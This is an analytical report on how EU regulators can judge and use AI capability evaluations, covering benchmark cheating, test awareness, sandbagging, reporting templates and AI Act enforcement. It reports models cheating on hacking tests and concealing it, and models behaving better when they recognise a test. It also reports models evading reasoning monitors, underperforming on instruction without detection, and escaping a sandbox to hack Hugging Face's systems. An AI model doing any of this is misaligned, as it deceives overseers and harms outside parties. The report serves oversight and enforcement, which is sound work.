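*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a study by the security company Dreadnode in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. In the other passes they cheated, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the evaluation's files. Telling the models not to cheat, in increasingly strict terms, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and in four models an instruction made cheating more common.

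Estimates of cheating vary widely. According to Kouremetis, NIST, the US standards institute, had found it in only 0.3% of logs from the hacking benchmark Cybench. In the Dreadnode study, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, so the closer comparison is with Dreadnode's share of all runs, which is about 15%, or roughly 50 times as high. NIST warned that its counts show what its tool detected in older data and are not an absolute claim about any model.

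In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its hacking tests. In one particularly persistent attempt, on a task AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Testers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. When AISI asked, models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

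AISI has people review the logs for every capability result it publishes. It also uses another model to look for cheating, but treats the number of cases that model finds as a minimum. A regulator should do at least as much before it relies on a high score. It could start with the successes that matter most, such as those that put a model over a threshold.

Once testers have found cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time:

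| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting the attempts as failures is METR's standard method, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving them out removes the data for several of the longest tasks. METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement. A regulator in this position should publish all three figures and, if they fall on different sides of a threshold, fix the test and run it again.

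Cheating can also be evidence of a different ability. A model that breaks into the scoring server has shown that it can hack a server, though not that it can solve the assigned puzzle. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). That run was useless as a test result, but it was better evidence of systemic risk than most benchmark scores are.

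Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. With so few scenarios, the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% is too small to show a real difference. Chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, so a regulator should check Gemini 3.8 Flash's high scores on other tests especially carefully. It should still check GPT-6.2 Astra's scores, because that model's behaviour in Gray Swan's scenarios may not carry over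 to a different test.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell when they are being tested, as Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). In late September that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests too. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that the model told safety researchers it would prefer "if we were just honest about what's happening".

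Later models seem to show more signs of test awareness. Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that future Astra models will always know when they are in a test unless OpenAI changes course. That is a guess, but the published figures probably understate how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

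A regulator needs to know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI distinguishes between a model that reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and one that acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. A model may notice that a maths question comes from an exam and still answer it as usual, which leaves the score unaffected. Recognition is a bigger problem in tests of conduct, such as whether a model deceives its user, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will still get a good result.

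The most direct check is to run the same task with and without a statement that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such a check on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

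If the finding holds more widely, the effect on test results could be large. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of its tests, testers will see it cheat about 12% of the time, compared with 34% in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

A small difference between the two versions is harder to interpret. The model may behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised the test both times.

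Recognition could also explain part of the low cheating rates in Gray Swan's table. There is no evidence that it does, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-6.2 Astra to be more honest. But cheating rates depend on the test. Gray Swan reports the same rate, 4.1%, for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, while on an unfinished benchmark that peralice describes, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

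A model has more trouble telling a test from real use when the tasks come from real work. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex, its coding agent. In it, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depended on that reasoning, some of the improvement may only mean that the misbehaviour was harder to see.

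METR makes a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was reassured that the model's faults were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR says it could become *more* worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to hide them. Only deep access to the company's internal systems would settle whether it had. A regulator therefore shouldn't count a fall in visible misbehaviour as an improvement until it has checked that the monitors still work, for example by planting known cases of misbehaviour and counting how many the monitors catch.

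### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on evaluations without getting caught, the model went undetected. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags without instructions, but it weakens any argument that a low score must be genuine because monitoring found nothing suspicious.

Some results should make testers suspect that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 right answers. A model that gets only 12 is three standard errors below that and may well be avoiding answers it knows. A drop in score from one version to the next is weaker evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on some biology tests, and Mowshowitz worries that it may have been sandbagging, but chance or more frequent refusals could also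 explain the drop.

Refusals are easy to mistake for inability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time on the harmless questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Counting those refusals as successes would raise its score on the strictest measure from 63.0% to 67.4%. The effect could be much larger on questions about dangerous subjects, where models refuse far more often. Testers can calculate the score twice, counting refusals first as failures and then as successes. The model's true ability should lie between the two scores, unless something else has distorted the result.

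A stronger check is to train the model further on some of the tasks and then test it on the others. If a little training produces a very large improvement, the model probably had most of the ability already. The check requires the model's weights or the provider's help, so the AI Office should save it for low scores that would decide a case.

### Replication

A replication should start with the same version of the model, which can be difficult because companies change and withdraw models. By the time Kelly and colleagues ran their evaluation, Google had withdrawn Gemini 3.5 Flash and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. They noticed and left the older model out. Otherwise, they would have published the newer model's results under the older model's name. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores from older system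 cards generally aren't directly comparable with new ones. The AI Office could order the provider to keep the tested version available until a case is closed.

The team should then copy the settings, including reasoning effort, tools, time limits and the number of attempts. It also helps to test the same model more than once before comparing it with another. According to *evalci*, when a model's answers involve some randomness, its score can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two different models. If a repeat run moves the score by five points, a five-point gap between two companies' models isn't evidence that one is better.

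How closely two results should agree depends on whether the teams used the same tasks. Suppose one team gets 62% on 200 tasks and a second team gets 54%. If the second team wrote 200 new tasks of the same kind, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, which isn't unusual. If it reused the first team's tasks, the choice of tasks can't explain the gap. Say the model always solves or always fails 160 of them and has an even chance on each of the other 40. Two runs would then typically differ by about 2 points, so if the gap is 8 points, the teams should look for a difference in their set-ups.

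A second team can also find mistakes by marking the stored answers itself, without running the model again. For *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google model marked all the answers. Kelly and colleagues then used an Anthropic model to review the failures, and the review found that only 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been right. A regulator should also have someone review a sample of the answers marked right, because lenient marking makes every model look more capable. Results can also be wrong because of how the test was set up. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after publishing the model's system card, because it had configured the test wrongly.

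The second team should be independent of the first and, ideally, of the provider. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

An exact replication repeats any mistake built into the test. If another team ran the Zero Energy cyber range with the same badly configured router, it would probably get the same result as AISI, partly because of the misconfiguration. A second team should therefore repeat the original test to check the result, then change the part most likely to be at fault and run the test again.

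### Why absence is harder to prove

The same statistical calculation applies to successes and failures. If a model breaks into a network in all 12 runs of a test, testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate in that test is at least 78%. If it fails in all 12, they can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 22%.

A success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure, because it has fewer possible explanations. A model can fail because it lacks the ability, but also because the prompt was poor, a tool broke, time ran out, or the model refused or deliberately underperformed. It can succeed without the ability only in a few ways, such as by cheating, guessing or remembering a leaked answer, and a careful reader of the log can often rule these out. Once they are ruled out, a single success on a hard task proves that the model can do it at least sometimes. Even many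 failures don't prove that it can't, since a better set-up might still work.

Even with a 22% chance per attempt, an attacker would succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 99% of the time. To be 95% confident that an attacker had less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, testers would need about 570 failures in a row. At $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for a success on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $96,000.

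A regulator can still reach a reasonable finding that a model lacks an ability, if several kinds of evidence point the same way:

- The task was solvable. A skilled person or another model succeeded with the same tools, so the set-up wasn't broken in the way AISI's impossible task was.
- More effort stopped helping. Better tools, more time and more attempts no longer raised the score.
- Further training on similar tasks made little difference.
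- The model also failed at simpler steps that the harmful task requires.
- Other tests of the same ability, run by a different team, gave similar results.

METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol rested on only part of such a case. Its own measurement had failed, but METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art and couldn't fully automate AI research. That judgement was sensible, but the other scores came from OpenAI. Before releasing a company from legal duties, the AI Office should want at least some of that evidence to come from its own tests.

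Any finding that a model lacks a capability should also state how much effort went into testing for it and have an expiry date, because the model may gain the capability as soon as somebody writes better software around it. A specific statement such as "The model failed 570 attempts with these tools in December 2026" will still be true if that happens, while "The model can't do this" will not.

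## Templates for reporting evaluations

The AI Office can rerun very few tests itself, so for most models its evidence will be what providers and evaluators wrote down, which depends largely on the reporting template. A finding such as "the model failed 570 attempts with these tools" is possible only if someone counted the attempts and listed the tools. Testers will count the questions a model refused if the template has a field for that number. Otherwise, the AI Office may have to ask for the figure a year later, when the company has withdrawn the model and deleted the logs.

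### The Model Documentation Form

The Code of Practice includes a form for all providers of general-purpose models. It belongs to the transparency chapter, whose drafting Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, led as co-chair and vice-chair of the working group. Several fields help a tester, but national authorities often see less detail than the AI Office:

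| Field | AI Office sees | National authorities see | Use to a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and public versions | Full entry | Full entry | Matching a score to a version |
| Proof of authenticity | File hash or web address | The same | Checking that two teams tested the same model |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion | Checking the compute estimate |
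| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Classification |
| Compute needed to run the model | Two significant figures | The same | Estimating what a test will cost |

A file hash is a string of characters calculated from the model's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. If customers reach the model through an online service, the provider can give a web address instead. The address is much weaker proof because it can stay the same when the provider replaces the model behind it.

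The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has no field for the results of capability tests, although its recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words. Providers describe how they looked for bias in the training data, for instance, but not whether the finished model treats people unequally. They don't have to send the form to the authorities until the AI Office requests it. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only strictly necessary items.

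### The Model Report

Test results belong in the safety and security Model Report, which only providers of models with systemic risk have to write. Independent experts appointed by the Commission as chairs and vice-chairs led the nine-month drafting of the report's rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

These rules require signatories to test models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the provider expects customers to use it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) notes that evaluations must also show internal validity (the score reflects the model and not a fault in the set-up), external validity (the result holds in real conditions) and reproducibility.

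A standard is harder to check than a field in a form. If a company writes only that it used state-of-the-art elicitation, the AI Office can't tell whether the model had five attempts at each task or 500. Some companies give such details. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies had published with the Code's elicitation rule. It found that Anthropic, for example, had reported flexible limits on text length in its cyber tests and the results of five attempts per task in some of its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic also ran its final rounds of safety tests on the version it released, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), so readers know the scores apply to the actual product.

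Companies can start from an example framework that METR (2025) based on the Code and released into the public domain. It has sections on what a Model Report contains and when to update the report.

A complete report doesn't prove that a company has complied with the law. According to the European Commission's text, even following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore goes too far when it writes that EU regulators will assume that a company which follows the Code complies with the Act.

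### Notifications and incident reports

When a provider gives notice that its model meets the condition for the systemic-risk class, it mainly reports training compute, but it may add test results to argue that the model is an exception. The AI Office should then ask for especially full details of how the provider got those results.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also track and report serious incidents. An incident report would reveal most about testing if it identified the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and any earlier test for the same behaviour. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the AI Office could then see whether the company had tested for the problem and missed it, or had never tested for it. A company that missed the problem needs a better test, while one that never tested for it needs a better list of risks.

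### STREAM

Researchers wrote the most detailed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). It sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities and includes a three-page template. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Four of the eight authors work at SecureBio or GovAI, which are also working on the AI Office's contract for these risks. That contract includes a reporting template, so the official template may well resemble STREAM.

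The criteria fall into six groups:

1. the threat that the test is relevant to, and the scores that would count for or against a dangerous capability;
2. the questions and how testers marked the answers;
3. the model version, safeguards and elicitation;
4. the results, with a margin of error;
5. a human baseline or another comparison;
6. the company's conclusions.

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. For example, a company gets half a point for giving a confidence interval and the full point if it also says how many times it ran the test. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a company gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

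The last group would be particularly useful to a regulator. Companies state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this before the test. They also report how much time the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant.

### Guidance from standards bodies

The American guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests in any field. The US testing centre within NIST published the first draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the international network was still citing that draft. The guidance is voluntary and has three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Under the guidance, testers should give confidence intervals or standard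 errors and qualify their claims, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that testers should report a model's reliability as well as its accuracy.

The international network, which includes the EU, based its own guide on the NIST draft. It recommends that when testers adjust their set-up, they record each change, why they made it and how it affected the score. An AI Office official could see from such a record whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped adjusting. But the guide leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies and most issues specific to AI agents, so a European template would need extra fields for many of the most important tests.

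A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides a template for public documentation of models. NIST plans to submit the final version as a proposal for an international standard. The template's only required main field identifies the model. The evaluation field is optional, so the template alone would do little for a regulator. However, anyone can write a "profile" that makes optional fields compulsory, for instance in a region with its own rules. The EU could use a profile to require test results without inventing a new format.

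### How published reports score

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who co-wrote STREAM, applied the standard to reports on leading models from spring 2025. They counted how many of its 28 criteria each test met at least partly. At most 23 can apply to any one test, because some criteria are alternatives to each other.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
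|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report contained the minimum, and for eight of those, at least one met the criterion in full. The companies could therefore improve their reports a lot just by copying each other. No report contained even the minimum for the other seven. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

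One of the missing details hid o3's improvement over o1, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, using a version in which the model picks a single right answer. When SecureBio later used the version it recommends, in which the model has to find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI mentioned the single-answer format in its report, but not how it might affect the result.

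Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that the model outscored experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts took a harder version than the model did, so that comparison favors the model.

The study is small, and its authors applied their own standard to reports that companies had published before the standard existed. Reporting may have improved since. But the problem extends beyond biology. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes short standard summaries of test results, describes how hard it was to gather consistent details for three popular models.

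### Filling in a one-line claim

Suppose a company reports that its new model "does not exceed the threshold" for expert-level help with virology. Nobody can check that sentence. This is what a fuller entry might contain:

| Entry | What the company reports | What the AI Office learns |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 58%, the experts' average, set before the test | The company didn't move the threshold to suit the score |
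| Model version | A version from three weeks before release | The released model may do better |
| Safeguards | On. The model refused 12 questions, which count as wrong | The score may understate its ability |
| Tools | None | Customers have web search, so they may get more help than the test shows |
| Attempts | One per question | Nobody knows whether more attempts would raise the score |
| Number of tasks | 150 private questions | The test is fairly small |
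| Score and 95% interval | 52% (44% to 60%) | The threshold is inside the interval |
| Human baseline | 12 virologists, who answered only questions in their own field | The experts' average, and so the threshold, may be too high |
| Who ran it | The company's own staff | No outsider has checked the result |

The entry doesn't support the claim, because the interval includes the threshold. The refusals alone could also change the result. The model got 78 of the 150 questions right, and it would have scored 90, or 60%, if it had also correctly answered the 12 it refused.

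The company hasn't necessarily been dishonest, but an accurate summary would be that a pre-release version scored 52% with safeguards on and no tools, and that we can't tell whether the model is below the threshold. The AI Office would also know to request a test of the released version with safeguards off and web search on. Even if the score stayed at 52%, the test would need about 270 questions to put the whole confidence interval below 58%.

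STREAM covers nearly all of these entries but has no criterion for who ran the test. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* covers this by recommending that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer and any conflicts of interest. The AI Office could record its planned scores for evaluators' independence in the same entry.

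### Box-ticking, secrets and cost

A company can fill in every field of a template and still run a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, since their standard measures only the quality of reporting. They tried to prevent empty answers by asking specific questions, such as whether someone independent had reviewed the answer key. The Canadian guidance warns that overly rigid templates can encourage gaming. The AI Office could reduce the problem by choosing one test from each report at random, requesting the logs and re-marking a sample of the answers. Such checks are easier when entries are specific, such as "150 questions" rather than "extensive testing".

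Companies may also object that details of their prompts and tools are trade secrets. This justifies leaving those details out of the public report, but not withholding them from the regulator, which has to protect confidential information. Under STREAM, a company loses no credit for leaving sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body that vouches for them.

Some published evaluation details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues show how to black out the pathogen's name and the genetic changes in a published test question while still letting readers judge how hard the task is. The Canadian guidance recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who needs to know about weaknesses to fix them.

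The reporting burden on small providers is limited because only models with systemic risk need a Model Report, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. Human baselines are the most expensive part. In one of their sample answers, 15 experts earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, or up to $24,000 in total before bonuses. A small company could instead show that its model scores below a more capable one that others have already tested. The AI Office could name a fixed reference model for each risk and publish its scores, so that the threshold doesn't rise with every new release.

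## Using test results in an enforcement case

The AI Office can start an enforcement case with a well-kept test record, but to finish one it must also tie the results to a particular breach or risk, hear the company's reply and defend its decision in court. As of 6 December 2026, it had publicly gone no further than asking questions, even in the case most likely to proceed, which began when a test got out of control.

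### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. Stan reports that they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then hacked into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test. It was the first documented case of an autonomous agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. Anthropic has reported that its own models broke into three outside organisations during tests.

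The incident proves that the models could hack a real company at least once, and nobody can object that the target was unrealistic. It doesn't show how often they would succeed, or whether OpenAI broke the law. To establish a breach, the AI Office would need to know how OpenAI had built the test environment, what risks it had considered beforehand and whether anyone had warned it.

The legal route from such an incident to a fine has several steps, and test results do a different job at each:

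| Step | What a test result can prove | What else the AI Office needs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and complaints (Article 89) | A model behaves in a worrying way | Signs that the fault is in the model, not in a product built on it |
| Requests for information (Article 91) | A provider's answer is hard to believe | The provider's own records |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | What the model can do and how well its safeguards hold | A realistic account of how this could cause harm in the EU |
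| Ordered measures (Article 93) | A risk is serious, or a fix works | Reasons why a milder measure wouldn't be enough |
| Fines (Article 101) | The provider's own tests were poor | Proof of a breach, and of intent or negligence |

### Monitoring and complaints

Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether providers comply with the Act and keep to any code of practice they have signed. The office can do some of this with an ordinary customer account and a public benchmark.

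Companies that build products on a general-purpose model, known as downstream providers, can also complain about the model's provider. A complaint must give reasons, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' main duties.

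Suppose a company sells an email assistant and finds that it obeys malicious instructions hidden in 30 of 200 test messages. The fault could be in the model or in the company's own software. If the model, tested without that software, obeys the instructions in 28 of the same messages, the fault is probably in the model. If it obeys only 2, the company should check its own product first. Even 28 failures wouldn't prove a breach, since the Act doesn't require a model to resist every attack.

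People who work with providers can use a separate whistleblower tool, which the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A whistleblower can supply evidence that no outside test can, such as a dated internal result that the company saw before releasing the model.

### Requests for information, August to December 2026

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, a European Commission request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

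The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, 22 days after its enforcement powers took effect. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, later said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

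The AI Office would learn little from a plain "yes" to that question, since OpenAI presumably thought its environment was secure until July. The AI Office would learn more by asking who last tried to break out of the environment, when, with which model and for how long.

Mätzler notes that each of these requests was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a "simple" request, but not for leaving it unanswered. Under the AI Act, it can fine a provider for failing to comply with any Article 91 request. A provider that didn't answer might still argue that the title had misled it, so the office should drop the word "simple".

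OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. By late November it had asked for more, including answers to some questions from the scientific panel. Asking about every escape, not just the ones in the news, helps to separate an isolated accident from a pattern, and a pattern is much better evidence of poor risk management.

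On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening an investigation wouldn't mean that the Commission had found a breach.

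American authorities are using older laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent both companies formal demands for documents on safety incidents in October. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both.

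### Ordering a provider to act

If the answers and any evaluation show a problem, the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the provider's representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
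- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them and reduce those risks. The Commission can therefore order a company to correct its documentation, but it has no equally clear power to order the company to repeat a badly run safety test. It can fine the company for the bad test, and it can also accept the company's commitment to reduce the risk and make that commitment binding.

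An order to reduce a risk must be based on an Article 92 evaluation. The British result on the Zero Energy cyber range is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can hack, but it can't replace that evaluation. The AI Office could use the result to decide what to test, and could repeat the exercise with the router fixed.

The power to restrict or withdraw a model is the most drastic of the three, but it has fewer written conditions than the power to order a better filter. The measure must still be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission would need to explain why a filter or limited access would not be enough. Withdrawal also achieves much less when anyone can download the model's weights, because copies will stay in circulation.

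A binding commitment should include a result that the AI Office can check. "Fewer than 1% of attacks succeed" is better than a vague promise to "improve the biological safeguards", provided the commitment also defines the attacks. To be 95% confident that a safeguard meets that target, testers would need about 300 independent attempts without a success, because a safeguard that failed 1% of the time would block all 300 only about 5% of the time.

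Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation (Springlex, 2024). The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts, though in an emergency it can act sooner and hear the provider afterwards. Ten working days is long enough to rerun a cyber range whose typical attack takes 15 hours, but not to recruit people for a new uplift study, so the office should share the data from such a study well before it proposes a measure.

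### Fines

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so smaller companies can be fined a larger share of their turnover. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is 15%.

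The choice of year for measuring turnover also matters for fast-growing companies. If "preceding" means the year before the decision, as in competition law, and a company's turnover grows from €20 billion to €60 billion during a long investigation, its maximum fine triples to €1.8 billion.

The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. If the AI Office finds a dangerous ability in December with tools that didn't exist in March, that doesn't show the provider was careless in March. The office should repeat the test with the tools and methods available in March. An email in which a safety researcher warned managers a week before release would be better evidence than either test.

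The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before imposing a fine. The implementing regulation that took effect in August also covers written observations, access to the Commission's file and limitation periods, according to the Future of Life Institute. When setting the fine, the Commission considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice.

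Access to the file creates a problem for secret tests, because the office can't usefully test a company's next model with questions its engineers have already seen. The office could show the questions only to the company's outside lawyers and experts, under a duty of confidentiality. It should still plan to retire any question that becomes evidence.

### Three findings and the evidence they need

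Suppose a company reports that its model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. The AI Office gives the same version ten attempts per task, and the model solves 58. That result could contribute to three different findings.

**The provider failed to test properly.** The gap between 12 and 58 suggests that the company didn't try hard enough. The office would still have to show that a competent tester would have made more attempts at the time, for example by pointing to what other companies did. If the extra attempts would have cost €2,000 and the model earns millions, the company will find it hard to justify skipping them. In the clearest cases, such as when a company never tested for a risk on its own list, the office can prove the breach without running any tests.

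To find that the model is dangerous, the office must show that the 58 tasks resemble real attacks and that people can get past the safeguards. It should also show that the model gives attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. This finding needs by far the strongest test evidence, because it is a prediction about harm outside the test, and the company can contest every step from the score to the prediction. An independent team should repeat any test that the finding depends on.

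A finding that a model is dangerous can justify an order to reduce the risk, but it doesn't by itself establish a breach. A fine requires a failure by the provider.

**The provider withheld information or access.** Suppose the AI Office asked for the company's earlier test runs, and the company left out one with 55 successes that appears in its logs. The request and the logs are enough to prove that the company withheld information, even if the office first became suspicious because of its own score of 58.

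The Commission has punished misleading answers before. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during the review of its purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had said it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically, but the Commission found that Facebook's staff had known this was possible.

Under the AI Act, giving the AI Office a misleading answer carries the same maximum fine as failing to reduce a systemic risk, and is much easier to prove. The office's first fine may therefore well be for a misleading answer. That would encourage companies to answer honestly later, but if the office brought only such cases, a company could avoid fines by accurately reporting its poor tests.

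### How EU courts check technical evidence

A provider can challenge a decision in the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. On complex technical questions, EU judges usually leave the Commission some discretion and don't redo its analysis, but they do check how it reached its conclusion. The courts have not yet ruled on evaluations under the AI Act, so the best guide is how they have treated technical evidence in other fields.

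Judges check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant information, and whether it can support the conclusion. The standard wording of this test comes from *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 judgment about a merger of packaging companies. For a model evaluation, the record should therefore contain failed and interrupted runs as well as successful ones. If the AI Office ran a test five times and kept only the highest score, the record would be incomplete even if that score was correct.

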